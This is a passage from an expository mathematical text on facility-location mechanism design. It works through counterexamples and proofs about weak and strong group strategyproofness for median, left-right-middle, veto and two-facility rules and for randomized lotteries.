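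Strong GSP fails even with city-block distance. Suppose five agents are at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (10, 10) and (10, 10). The facility again goes to (1, 1), so the first two agents each have a cost of 1 and the third has a cost of 2. If the first two report (0.5, 0.5) and the others are truthful, the facility moves there. The first two still each have a cost of 1, but the third agent's cost falls from 2 to 1. The coalition of the first three agents is therefore a counterexample to strong GSP.

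Chan and colleagues remark without proof that, with city-block distance in two dimensions, line mechanisms keep their properties when applied to each coordinate. For generalized medians, this is true of weak GSP but not of strong GSP. MinMaxP, for example, is strongly GSP on a line. Suppose we apply it to each coordinate with a prediction of (5, 5) and agents at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The facility goes to (1, 1), because 1 is the largest report in each coordinate. If the first two agents both report (0.5, 0.5), the facility goes there instead, which is closer to the third agent and no farther from the other two.

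In three dimensions, even weak GSP fails. Suppose three agents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and two more are at (10, 10, 10). The facility goes to (1, 1, 1), and the first three agents each have a cost of 2. If those three all report (0, 0, 0), the facility goes there, and each has a cost of 1. Tang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the other two agents are at (1, 1, 1).

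These agents make the same kind of trade as the three agents on the star. Each member loses in the one coordinate that already suits it and gains the same amount in each of the other two. In two dimensions, each member has only one other coordinate to gain in, so the gain can at best cancel the loss.

### Agents with several locations

Random dictator is weakly GSP on a line if each agent has one location, but a version for agents with several locations is not. In a model that Procaccia and Tennenholtz study, each agent controls several points on a line, such as properties on a street, and its cost is the sum of their distances from the facility, so its favourite site is the median of its points. This version of random dictator picks an agent with probability proportional to the number of points it controls and places the facility at the median of that agent's reported points. It is SP because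 an agent's report matters only if the mechanism picks that agent, and an honest report then puts the facility at the agent's favourite site.

Suppose agent 1's points are −3, −2 and 1, and agent 2's are −1, 2 and 3. Their medians are −2 and 2, and the mechanism places the facility at each with probability 1/2. Agent 1's cost is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 if the facility is at −2 and 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 if it is at 2, so its expected cost is 7. By symmetry, agent 2's expected cost is also 7. If both agents report that all their points are at 0, the facility is certain to be at 0. Each agent's cost is then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so both gain.

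Two agents are enough here because their costs are not proportional to the distance from their favourite site. As the facility moves right from −2, agent 1's cost rises by 1 per unit until the facility reaches 1. After that it rises by 3 per unit, because the facility is moving away from all three of the agent's points. Moving the facility from −2 to 0 therefore raises agent 1's cost by only 2, while moving it from 2 to 0 lowers that cost by 4. An agent with squared-distance costs gains from a compromise for the same reason.

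Procaccia and Tennenholtz find this failure somewhat counterintuitive, because a similar deterministic mechanism is weakly GSP. That mechanism replaces each agent's points with copies of their median and then takes the median of all the copies. In the example, there are three copies of −2 and three of 2, and the mechanism picks the left of the two middle copies, which is −2. Agent 1 already has its favourite site, so it would not gain from moving the facility to 0. Under the lottery, both agents can gain from that move, because each gives up a chance of its own favourite site to avoid the risk of getting the other's.

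The result also depends on how an agent combines its distances. If an agent's cost is the distance to its farthest point instead of the sum, Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that this cost equals the distance from the facility to the midpoint of the agent's two outermost points, plus a constant, so the agent behaves as if it had a single location at that midpoint. A random dictator that places the facility at the chosen agent's midpoint is weakly GSP by the same proof as for agents with one location.

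### Searching a grid

When no compromise is obvious, a computer can search for a counterexample. We choose a finite set of points and let the agents' true locations and reports range over them. The outcomes don't have to be in this set. For every profile, coalition and joint report, the program computes the members' costs before and after the lie.

With 3 agents and 5 points, there are 5³ = 125 profiles. To test SP, the program tries 5 reports for each agent at every profile, which makes 125 × 15 = 1,875 checks. To test coalitions, it tries 5 reports for each single agent, 25 joint reports for each of the three pairs, and 125 for the group of three. That makes 215 checks at each profile and 26,875 in total.

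With n agents and m points, there are m^n × nm single-agent checks and m^n × ((m + 1)^n − 1) coalition checks. For 5 agents and 11 points, that is about 8.9 million single-agent checks and 40 billion coalition checks.

A simpler program with fewer checks computes the outcome for each of the 125 profiles once, then compares every profile x with every other profile x', for a total of 125 × 124 = 15,500 comparisons. It treats x as the true profile and x' as the reported one, so the liars are the agents whose entries differ. The mechanism fails weak GSP if every liar gains in any comparison. It fails strong GSP if, in any comparison, no liar loses and at least one agent gains. That agent need not be a liar, because a truthful agent who gains can join the coalition without changing its report.

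If the mechanism is deterministic and is known to be SP, the program can test weak GSP using only common reports. There are 7 coalitions and 5 possible common reports at each of the 125 profiles, so this takes 4,375 checks. The grid must then include the sites that a coalition might want.

Rounding errors can make an indifferent member appear to gain or lose slightly. Using exact fractions avoids this for lotteries on a line or with city-block distance. With straight-line distance, the program should ignore differences below a small threshold, and we should check any counterexample by hand.

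As with SP, a search that finds no counterexample proves nothing about points not on the grid. For example, suppose we test the coordinate-wise median with three agents, straight-line distance and the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (10, 10). The search finds no violation of weak GSP. If we replace (0, 0) with (0.5, 0.5), it finds the joint lie that lowers two agents' costs from 1 to 0.71.

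A finer grid doesn't help a search that uses too few agents. With three agents and city-block distance, the coordinate-wise median is weakly GSP in any number of dimensions. In each coordinate, the median of three values is between any two of them, so every pair's combined distance to the facility is as small as possible, and no two agents can both gain. A search with three agents would therefore miss the failure that occurs in three dimensions with five agents.

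A complete search that finds no counterexample is a proof if the real problem is finite. For example, if three agents can live only at five known bus stops and can report only those stops, then only 125 profiles are possible, and such a search proves that the mechanism is weakly GSP for those agents and stops.

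## Coalitions in which some gain and none loses

To show that a weakly GSP mechanism is not strongly GSP, we need a coalition with an indifferent member. We look for an agent who can lie without changing its own cost, and then for a second agent who gains from the lie. The second agent may report truthfully.

A proof of weak GSP often helps in finding a coalition in which some gain and none loses, because it identifies a member who doesn't gain from a joint lie. Under the median, this member loses whenever the facility moves, so the median is also strongly GSP. Under other mechanisms, this member may be neither better nor worse off, and the profiles where that happens are the ones to check for such a coalition.

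### Two permitted sites

Suppose a town can build only at 0 or 1, and an odd number of agents live between the two sites. A report below 1/2 counts as a vote for 0, a report of 1/2 or more counts as a vote for 1, and the town builds at the site with more votes.

With agents at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the facility goes to 1 by two votes to one. If one of the agents at 0.5 reports 0 instead, the facility goes to 0. The agent who misreports is 0.5 from the facility either way, but the distance for the agent at 0 falls from 1 to 0. These two agents form a coalition in which one gains and none loses, so the rule isn't strongly GSP.

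The mechanism is weakly GSP, like every deterministic SP mechanism on a line. An agent who would gain from moving the facility to the other site is closer to that site and already votes for it. If every member of a coalition would gain from the move, the coalition can only take votes away from the site it wants by misreporting.

The counterexample needs an agent exactly halfway between the sites, but a small favour could persuade an agent near the midpoint to tell the same lie. If an agent at 0.51 does so, its distance to the facility rises only from 0.49 to 0.51, while the agent at 0 still ends up a full unit closer.

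Counting ties differently doesn't solve the problem. If a report of exactly 1/2 counts as a vote for 0, the same thing happens with agents at 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If it counts for neither site, an agent at 0.5 can still cast a vote by reporting 0 or 1. Even a dictatorship, which is strongly GSP when the facility can go anywhere, is not strongly GSP here. Suppose the town builds on the site nearer to agent 1's report. If agent 1 is at 0.5, both sites are equally far away, so agent 1 can misreport to get another agent the site that agent prefers.

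With three or more agents, strong GSP leaves almost nothing:

1. Suppose the agents other than agent i disagree, meaning that at least one is closer to 0 and at least one is closer to 1. If agent i's report could decide the site, an agent i at 0.5 could pick either site at no cost to itself. Whichever site the truthful reports produced, one of the others would prefer the other site and could form a coalition with agent i. So agent i's report can't matter when the others disagree.
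2. We can turn any profile with disagreement into any other by changing one report at a time, always while the other agents disagree. For example, if agents 1 and 2 disagree, agent 3 can move to agent 1's side, and agent 1 is then free to move. The mechanism must therefore use the same site at all these profiles. Call this site the default.
3. If the mechanism ever uses the other site, the grand-coalition test requires it to do so whenever no agent is closer to the default and at least one is closer to the other site.

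Apart from constant mechanisms, the only possibility is to build at the default if any agent is closer to it, and at the other site otherwise. (If all the agents are exactly halfway, either site will do.) This veto rule is strongly GSP. To move the facility away from the default, every agent who is closer to the default would have to lie, and each would lose. If the truthful outcome is the other site, nobody is closer to the default, so nobody gains from moving the facility to the default.

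The rule gives every agent a veto. If the default is 0 and there are 99 agents at 1 and one at 0.4, the town builds at 0. Barberà and colleagues derive the general form of strongly GSP rules with two outcomes, for any set of possible preferences.

### Facilities that agents want far away

For an undesirable facility, such as a landfill or a chemical factory, the usual model assumes that each agent wants to maximize its distance from the facility, so an agent gains by ending up farther away. If the possible sites are 0 and 1, an agent at x is at distance x from 0 and 1 − x from 1. It therefore ranks the two sites as an agent at 1 − x would if the facility were desirable. The results for two permitted sites carry over once we reverse the votes.

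Cheng, Yu and Zhang studied a majority rule of this kind in 2013. Cheng and Zhou (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*, report that it is weakly GSP and has a ratio of 3 for the total distance. Since larger distances are now better, the ratio is the highest possible total divided by the mechanism's total. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* describes a version that counts agents at 1/2 in the left half. This version builds the facility at 0 if the right half has at least as many agents as the left, and at 1 otherwise.

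This version fails strong GSP with agents at 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The left half has two agents and the right half has one, so the facility goes to 1, where the third agent is. If one of the agents at 0.5 reports 1, the facility goes to 0. The third agent's distance rises from 0 to 1, and the agent who misreported is still 0.5 away.

A town that can build anywhere can avoid such ties for a desirable facility by using the median, but not for an unwanted one. Under an SP mechanism, each agent then gets the point on its menu that is farthest from it. A point between two other menu points is never the farthest from anyone, so no menu has more than two points. Han and Du (2012) prove in *Moneyless strategy-proof mechanism on single-sinked policy domain* that a deterministic SP mechanism on an interval has at most two outcomes across all reports, so it is either constant or chooses between two fixed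 sites. They also show that all these mechanisms are weakly GSP.

Han and Du's theorem states that the choice depends on how many agents are on each side of their points of indifference. This holds for anonymous mechanisms, but their lemma for two agents also allows one agent to decide alone. Their result doesn't require agents to rank sites by distance, so an agent may dislike a facility to its left more than an equally distant one to its right, which moves its point of indifference away from the midpoint. In *Domains, Ranges and Strategy-Proofness*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno also find that SP rules have at most two outcomes if agents can have any single-dipped preference, but that this limit changes for some narrower sets of preferences.

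For three or more agents who care only about distance, the argument about two sites covers every deterministic mechanism. The only strongly GSP ones are constant mechanisms and veto rules. A constant mechanism has an infinite ratio, because all the agents may live at a site other than the chosen one. A veto rule with sites 0 and 1 has a ratio of 2n − 1. If the default is 1, one agent just to the right of 1/2 can keep the facility there even if the other n − 1 agents live at 0. The total distance is then about n − 1/2, compared with about 1/2 if the facility were at 0. With 100 agents, the ratio is 199, compared with 3 for the majority rule.

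A mechanism that ignores the reports and builds at 0 or 1 with equal probability does much better. Every agent's expected distance from the facility is 1/2, whatever the agent's location. The expected total is therefore n/2, and the highest possible total is at most n, so the ratio is 2. The mechanism is strongly GSP because no agent can influence the outcome. This works only because the facility is unwanted. When the facility is desirable, a mechanism that ignores the reports has an infinite ratio.

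Lotteries that use the reports can do better still, but the ones in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* are only weakly GSP. One of them has a ratio of 3/2 for the total distance. If n_1 agents are in the left half and n_2 in the right, it builds at 0 with probability

(n_2² + 2n_1n_2) / (n_1² + n_2² + 4n_1n_2)

and at 1 otherwise. This probability falls as n_1 rises. Agents to the left of 1/2 want it to fall, but they already count towards n_1, so they can't lower it by lying. Agents to the right of 1/2 can't raise it for the same reason. An agent at exactly 1/2 is indifferent between all lotteries over the two sites, however. With agents at 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the probability of 0 is 5/13. If one of the agents at 0.5 reports 1, it rises to 8/13, and so does the third agent's expected distance.

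Indifference is more common when some agents don't mind the facility. A school is noisy and brings traffic, but a family with children may not object to living near one. Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021), in *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences*, study agents whose locations are public but who report which facilities they dislike. An agent who doesn't dislike a facility is equally happy with every site for it, so it can misreport to help another agent without making itself worse off.

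Li and colleagues relate this problem to approval voting, in which voters may approve any number of candidates. Suppose one voter approves only A, two approve both A and B, and two approve only B. B wins by four approvals to three. If the two voters who like both candidates stop approving B, A wins by three to two. The voter who approves only A gains, and the two who changed their votes lose nothing. The voting rule is still weakly GSP, because voters who all gain from replacing B with A must already approve A and not B.

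For a single facility on an interval, Li and colleagues find a weakly GSP mechanism that always achieves the highest possible total welfare, but no strongly GSP mechanism has a ratio below 5/3. They also give a strongly GSP mechanism that achieves 5/3. It ignores the reported dislikes and uses the public locations to choose among the two ends of the interval and its centre. Their lower-bound argument shows that the agents' locations must essentially determine the site under any strongly GSP mechanism.

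### The left-right-middle mechanism against coalitions

LRM picks the leftmost and rightmost reports with probability 1/4 each and their midpoint with probability 1/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that it is weakly GSP by considering a joint lie that moves the left end outwards by s and the right end outwards by t, where a negative value means a move inwards. A coalition can always push an end outwards, but it can pull an end inwards only if every agent at that end is a member and lies.

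1. If both ends stay put or move outwards, the distances to the ends add s/4 + t/4 to any agent's expected cost. The midpoint moves by half the difference between s and t, which saves the agent at most |s − t|/4. The agent's cost therefore rises by at least half the smaller of s and t, or stays the same if that is zero. Nobody gains.
2. If the left end moves inwards and the right end doesn't, the leftmost agent is a member. The left end and the midpoint both move away from it, and the right end doesn't come closer, so it loses.
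3. If the right end moves inwards and the left end doesn't, the rightmost agent loses in the same way.
4. If both ends move inwards, the leftmost and rightmost agents are both members. All possible sites are still between them, so their two distances to the facility always add up to the distance between the agents. The sum of their expected costs is the same as before, and they can't both gain.

In the fourth case, suppose the left end moves inwards by a and the right end by b. The leftmost agent's expected cost changes by (a − b)/2 and the rightmost agent's by (b − a)/2. (Procaccia and Tennenholtz's formulas for this case treat the shifts as inward distances, although they define them as outward ones. The sum is constant either way.)

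If a equals b, neither end agent gains or loses, and an agent between them may gain. Chan and colleagues use this to show that LRM isn't strongly GSP. Suppose three agents are at 0, 1 and 2. If they report truthfully, the middle agent has an expected cost of 1/2 and the other two each have an expected cost of 1. If all three report 1, the facility is certain to go there, so the middle agent's cost falls to 0 and the others' costs stay at 1.

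The table compares this lie with two others at the same profile.

| Reports | Possible sites | Cost of agent at 0 | Cost of agent at 1 | Cost of agent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (truthful) | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows why both end agents have to lie. If only the agent at 0 reports 1, its own cost rises to 1.5. No lie by a single agent can refute strong GSP for LRM, because a lie that moves an end outwards benefits nobody, as the first case shows, and a lie that moves an end inwards raises the liar's own cost. Under the two-site majority rule, by contrast, a lie by one indifferent agent was enough to refute strong GSP.

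The last row also shows that the deal is fragile. If the agent at 0 keeps the deal and reports 1, the agent at 2 can halve its cost by reporting 2 instead. The end agents gain nothing if both keep the deal, and each risks a loss if the other breaks it, so the middle agent might have to compensate both.

However, the opportunity exists whenever at least one agent is strictly between the two ends. With agents at 0, 1 and 5, for example, the end agents each have an expected cost of 2.5 and the middle agent has an expected cost of 2. If the end agents each shift their reports inwards by 1, to 1 and 4, their expected costs stay at 2.5 and the middle agent's falls to 1.5.

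With only two agents, nobody is between the ends, and LRM is strongly GSP. In the first case nobody gains, in the second and third an end agent loses, and in the fourth one agent can gain only if the other loses.

Chan and colleagues also find that a mixture of LRM and MinMaxP is weakly but not strongly GSP. A mixture of weakly GSP mechanisms is not always weakly GSP, but the four cases still work here because the same agents fail to gain under both mechanisms. If both ends move outwards, nobody gains under MinMaxP either. If only the left end moves inwards, MinMaxP can't bring the facility closer to the leftmost agent. If both ends move inwards, MinMaxP also keeps the facility between the two end agents. Strong GSP fails at (0, 1, 2) with a prediction of 1, because MinMaxP chooses 1 with or without the lie and the middle agent still benefits from the change in LRM's lottery.

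### Why strong GSP limits lotteries to a ratio of 2

The Left-Right-Middle (LRM) mechanism has an approximation ratio of 3/2 for the maximum cost. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof mechanism, randomized or not, has a lower ratio. Chan and colleagues show that no strongly group strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below 2 on a line.

The proof starts from the fact that, on a line, replacing a lottery by its mean hurts no agent. By the grand-coalition test, a unanimous, strongly GSP mechanism therefore never randomizes between sites on opposite sides of an agent. LRM randomizes this way at (0, 1, 2), where it may place the facility on either side of the middle agent.

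Suppose a strongly GSP mechanism for three agents has a ratio below 2. Because the ratio is finite, the mechanism is unanimous.

1. Start with agents at 0, 1 and 2. The lowest possible maximum cost is 1. If the lottery's mean is c, its expected maximum cost is at least 1 + |c − 1|, so c must be strictly between 0 and 2. Since the lottery can't have sites on both sides of any agent, all its sites are between 0 and 1 or all are between 1 and 2. Assume they are between 0 and 1. The other case is a mirror image.
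2. Move the third agent from 2 to 2.01. By the same reasoning, the new lottery's sites are all between 0 and 1 or all between 1 and 2.01.
3. Suppose they are between 1 and 2.01. An agent truly at 2 had an expected cost of at least 1 when it told the truth. By SP, it can't reduce this cost by reporting 2.01. But the only point between 1 and 2.01 that is as far as 1 away from 2 is the point 1 itself. The facility must therefore go to 1 for certain, and this point also belongs to the interval from 0 to 1.
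4. In either case, the facility is still between 0 and 1. Move the third agent another 0.01 to the right and repeat the argument.

The facility never goes past 1, however far the third agent moves. When the third agent is at z, its distance from the facility is at least z − 1, while a facility at z/2 would be within z/2 of every agent. The mechanism's ratio is therefore at least 2(z − 1)/z. This bound is 1.9 when z is 20 and 1.99 when z is 200, and it approaches 2 as z grows, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism's ratio is below 2.

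The steps must be small because comparing neighbouring profiles using SP is useful only if the facility has no room to jump past the agent. If the third agent moved from 2 to 10 at once, the facility might jump to 5. An agent truly at 2 would then be 3 away from the facility and have no reason to report 10, so SP wouldn't rule out the jump.

The proof extends to more than three agents if we put the extra ones at 1. It doesn't extend to two, since LRM is strongly GSP for two agents and has a ratio of 3/2. With two agents at 0 and 2, there is no agent between them to constrain a lottery over the points there.

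For three or more agents, randomization does not improve the worst-case ratio for maximum cost among strongly GSP mechanisms. Choosing the median or the leftmost report already gives a ratio of 2. Predictions don't help in the worst case either, because a mechanism that uses predictions becomes an ordinary mechanism once the prediction is fixed, and the bound then applies to it. Chan and colleagues conclude that MinMaxP, whose ratio never exceeds 2, has the best possible guarantee against bad predictions among strongly GSP mechanisms.

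### Agents with an interval of best sites

Deterministic medians can also fail strong GSP if agents have more than one best site. For example, if an agent wants to minimize its total distance from an even number of locations, every point between the two middle locations is equally good for it.

*Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* considers agents with several locations who can misstate a location, leave one out or report one several times. It finds that every anonymous, efficient mechanism that is SP against all these lies replaces each agent's reported locations with one representative point, a fixed fraction of the way along the agent's interval of best sites. The mechanism then takes the median of these n points and n − 1 phantoms.

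These mechanisms are all weakly GSP. If a joint lie moves the facility left, at least one member's representative point must have moved from at or right of the old facility to the left of it. That member's interval therefore reaches at least as far right as the old facility. If the interval contains the old facility, the member already had a best site and can't gain. If the whole interval is to the right of the old facility, moving the facility left makes the member worse off. The same argument applies when the lie moves the facility right.

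However, a member's total distance does not change if its interval contains both the old and the new site. Suppose the phantoms are at 0 and 10, and the mechanism represents each agent by the midpoint of its interval. Agent 1 has properties at 4 and 6, agent 2 has one property at 4, and agent 3 has one at 6. The facility goes to 5, the median of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. If agent 1 reports that both its properties are at 6, the facility moves to 6. Agent 1's total distance is still 2, and agent 3's distance falls from 1 to 0. Agent 1 could instead have helped agent 2 by reporting that both its properties are at 4.

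This can also happen when the representative point isn't the midpoint. If the mechanism uses the left end of the interval, agent 1 can help agent 3, and if it uses the right end, agent 1 can help agent 2. Unlike the tie in the two-site rule, this tie doesn't depend on an exact position, because agent 1 is indifferent along the whole stretch from 4 to 6. A longer interval would give agent 1 more room to help the others.

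*Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* says that most of these mechanisms fail strong GSP. Its counterexamples don't cover the mechanisms that pick the leftmost or rightmost representative point, some of which satisfy it. Suppose the mechanism represents each agent by the right end of its interval and puts the facility at the leftmost of these points. To move the facility right, the agents whose intervals end at the facility must lie, and they lose because the facility leaves their intervals. Moving it left helps nobody, because every agent's interval ends at the facility or to its right. If the mechanism used the left ends instead, an agent with properties at 0 and 4 could report both at 3 and move the facility from 0 to a neighbour at 3 without becoming worse off.

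Strong GSP holds again for the whole family if every agent has a unique best site, for example when each controls an odd number of locations. An agent's cost then rises whenever the facility moves away from that site. The coalition member who previously neither gained nor lost now loses, so the proof for the ordinary median applies again.

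## Placing two or more facilities

Suppose a town builds two libraries and each resident uses the nearer one. Minimizing the social cost is then no longer strategyproof, even on a line. Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton (2025), in *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, describe location profiles such as −100, 0, 0 and 101. The best sites are 0 and 101, so the resident at −100 has a cost of 100. If that resident reports −102, the best sites for the reported locations are −102 and 0, and the resident's cost falls to 2.

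A second facility also makes indifference much more common. An agent who already has a facility at its own location doesn't care where the other one goes. It may be able to help someone else by misreporting its location, without becoming worse off itself, so even very simple rules can be weakly but not strongly GSP.

### Two dictators

Suppose a mechanism places one facility at agent 1's report and the other at agent 2's. If these two agents are truthful, each has a facility at their own location and can't gain from any lie. The other agents' reports don't affect where the facilities go. Any coalition that moves a facility must therefore include agent 1 or agent 2, neither of whom can gain, so the mechanism is weakly group strategyproof.

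With three or more agents, the mechanism isn't strongly GSP. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are at 0 and agent 3 is at 1. Truthful reports put both facilities at 0, but if agent 2 reports 1 instead, the facilities go to 0 and 1. Agent 2's cost is still 0, because it can use the facility at 0, and agent 3's cost falls from 1 to 0. The coalition of agents 2 and 3 can therefore misreport in a way that helps agent 3 without hurting agent 2, which violates strong GSP.

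As with two permitted sites, agent 2 does not have to be exactly indifferent if it is willing to accept a small loss to help agent 3. If agent 2 is at 0.01, the same lie increases its distance to the nearest facility by 0.01 and reduces agent 3's by 0.99.

The same problem can arise without a dictator. In *Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions*, Fotakis and Tzamos (2013) note that rules are weakly GSP if they always place the facilities at the same positions in the left-to-right order of the reports. One such rule uses the two leftmost reports. With agents at 0, 0 and 1, one of the agents at 0 can report 1 and bring a facility to the third agent, as before.

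With two facilities, a dictator can misreport to lower another agent's cost without raising its own. Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024), in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, point out that a rule is SP if it puts one facility at agent 1's report and places the other by any function of that report. Suppose the second facility always goes one unit to the left of the first. With agent 1 at 0 and agent 2 at 1, the facilities go to 0 and −1. If agent 1 reports 1 instead, they go to 1 and 0, so agent 2's cost falls from 1 to 0 and agent 1's stays at 0.

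### The leftmost and rightmost reports

Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose placing two facilities at the leftmost and rightmost reports. They describe this rule as group strategyproof in the weak sense, but it is also group strategyproof in the strong sense.

Let the outermost agents be at L and R. Every agent is between L and R, so an agent can gain from a joint lie only if a new facility is strictly between these two points. If the new leftmost report is strictly between L and R, every agent at L must have lied, and both facilities are now to the right of L. The cost of the agents at L therefore rises above 0. If the new rightmost report is strictly between L and R, the cost of the agents at R rises in the same way. A joint lie that helps anyone therefore hurts a member of the coalition.

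For the maximum cost, the rule has a ratio of 2. In the best solution, every agent shares a facility with one of the two outermost agents, so its distance from that agent is at most twice the lowest possible maximum cost. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that no deterministic SP mechanism achieves a lower ratio with three or more agents.

The rule's approximation ratio for the social cost is n − 2. If one agent is at 0, n − 2 agents are at 1 and one is at 10, the rule builds at 0 and 10, for a social cost of n − 2. Building at 1 and 10 would give a social cost of 1.

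This ratio is poor when there are many agents, but no deterministic SP rule has a better one. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) prove in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* that with five or more agents on a line, a deterministic SP mechanism with a bounded ratio either always places the facilities at the two outermost reports or has exactly one dictator, whose report always receives a facility. A ratio is bounded if it never exceeds some function of the number of agents. An anonymous mechanism can't have a single dictator, so the leftmost-and-rightmost rule is the only anonymous one with a bounded ratio.

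In this setting, every deterministic, anonymous SP rule with a bounded approximation ratio is therefore also strongly GSP, so a designer can require protection against coalitions without ruling out any of these rules.

The same isn't true of rules with a dictator. Suppose one facility goes to agent 1's report. Let a be the distance from that report to the farthest report on its left, and b the distance to the farthest on its right. If b is greater than a, the second facility goes a distance of max{b, 2a} to the right of agent 1's report. Otherwise it goes a distance of max{a, 2b} to the left.

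Agents other than agent 1 might exaggerate to bring the second facility to their side, but the doubling would then put it too far away to help them. The rule is weakly GSP, and its ratio for the social cost is at most n − 1, because no agent's cost exceeds the lowest possible social cost.

But it isn't strongly GSP. With agent 1 at 0 and the others at 1, 1, 2 and 3, the facilities go to 0 and 3. If agent 1 reports 2, then a and b are both 1, so the first facility goes to 2 and the second goes 2 units to its left, to agent 1's true location at 0. Agent 1 still has a cost of 0, and the cost of the agent at 2 falls from 1 to 0.

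Lu and colleagues show that there are many more rules with a dictator than researchers had recognized. They prove that these rules must place the second facility at or beyond one of the outermost reports, or at the same place as the first facility, and they find three new classes of such rules. They prove that the new classes are strategyproof, but whether a coalition can gain by misreporting must still be checked for each rule.

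Predictions don't remove the linear ratio. If an SP mechanism has a bounded ratio when the prediction is bad, its ratio still grows in proportion to n when the prediction is perfect. The same limit applies to weakly and strongly GSP mechanisms.

The leftmost-and-rightmost rule has no good counterpart in many other settings. Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic, anonymous SP mechanism has a bounded approximation ratio for three or more facilities on a line. For two facilities on a star, no deterministic SP mechanism has a bounded ratio, whether or not it is anonymous.

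### Groups that share a location

*Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2010) proves that under any SP mechanism, agents at the same location can't gain by lying together, so these coalitions don't need a separate check.

If several agents with the same true location all lie, they can return to the truth one at a time. Under a strategyproof mechanism, no agent's return raises its own cost. These agents always have equal costs because they share a true location, so no return raises the cost of any of them. Their cost when all are truthful is therefore no higher than when they all lied.

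The proof works for any number of facilities and for lotteries. Therefore, if a coalition can manipulate an SP mechanism in a way that violates weak or strong GSP, its members must be in at least two places.

### Lotteries for the maximum cost

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also give a randomized SP mechanism for two facilities on a line, with a ratio of 5/3 for the maximum cost. It splits the agents at the midpoint between the outermost reports. In each half, it measures how far the farthest agent is from that half's outer end, and it calls the larger of the two distances D. The facilities go to:

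- the two ends with probability 1/2;
- the points D inwards from each end with probability 1/6;
- the points D/2 inwards from each end with probability 1/3.

With agents at 0, 3 and 100, D is 3.

| Facilities | Probability | Cost of agent at 0 | Cost of agent at 3 | Cost of agent at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 and 97 | 1/6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 and 98.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
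| Expected cost | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest possible maximum cost is D/2. The mechanism's maximum cost is D in the first two cases and D/2 in the third, or 5D/6 on average, which gives the ratio of 5/3.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz left open whether this mechanism is weakly GSP, and no later paper seems to have answered the question. The following argument shows that the mechanism is weakly GSP.

A truthful agent at distance s from the nearer end has an expected cost of D/3 or 2s/3, whichever is larger. If a joint lie changes D to D', the expected cost at every location is at least D'/3. At a location between the new ends, it is also at least 2/3 of the distance to the nearer new end.

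1. Suppose D' is at least D. If an end moves inwards, the agents truly at that end are members. Their cost was D/3 and is now at least D'/3, so they don't gain. If neither end moves inwards, no agent is closer to an end than before, so nobody gains.
2. Suppose D' is less than D and every member gains. If an end moves inwards by m, the agents truly there now have a cost of m + D'/3. They gain only if m is less than (D − D')/3.
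3. Some agent was at distance D from its nearer end and had a cost of 2D/3. Its distance to each new end is more than D − (D − D')/3, which is greater than D'. Truthful agents are always within D' of an end, so this agent must have lied.
4. An agent between the ends and more than D' from both has a cost equal to its distance to the nearer end minus D'/3. For this agent, that is more than D − (D − D')/3 − D'/3 = 2D/3. It loses, which contradicts the assumption that every member gains.

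The mechanism isn't strongly GSP. Suppose the agents are at 0, 3 and 100, and the first two both report 1. The facilities then go to 1 and 100 for certain. The first two agents' costs stay at 1 and 2, but the third agent's cost falls from 1 to 0.

For more than two facilities, Fotakis and Tzamos propose a lottery called Equal Cost. It covers all reports with k intervals of equal length ℓ, where k is the number of facilities and ℓ is as small as possible. When costs are proportional to distance, a single coin toss places the facilities either at the left ends of the odd-numbered intervals and the right ends of the even-numbered ones, or at the opposite ends. Every truthful agent has an expected cost of ℓ/2. For any number of facilities, the approximation ratio is at most 2 for the maximum cost and at most n for the social cost.

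Equal Cost is weakly GSP. If a joint lie doesn't shorten the intervals, nobody gains. If it does, some agent must be at least ℓ/2 from the middle of every new interval, because otherwise intervals shorter than ℓ would have covered all the true locations. That agent must have lied, and its expected cost is at least ℓ/2, so it doesn't gain.

The mechanism is not strongly GSP, however, because a coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none lose. With two facilities and agents at 0, 1, 2 and 100, the intervals are [0, 2] and [100, 102], and each agent has an expected cost of 1. If the agents at 0 and 2 both report 1, the facilities go to 1 and 100. The two agents who lied still have a cost of 1, while the other two agents' costs fall to 0.

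This tie depends on costs being proportional to distance. Fotakis and Tzamos also consider strictly concave costs, which rise more slowly as distance grows, as travel time does when people switch from walking to driving. Agents with these costs prefer a gamble between a short and a long distance to a certain trip of the average distance. Shortening the intervals reduces the variation in distance, so the agent who was indifferent under proportional costs is now worse off. For concave costs, Fotakis and Tzamos adjust the lottery to keep all agents' expected costs equal, and the adjusted lottery is strongly GSP.

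When there is exactly one more agent than facilities, one lottery is strongly GSP even if costs are proportional to distance. It picks one agent, the "loser", and places a facility at every other agent's reported location. Its approximation ratio for social cost is 2.

### Lotteries for the social cost

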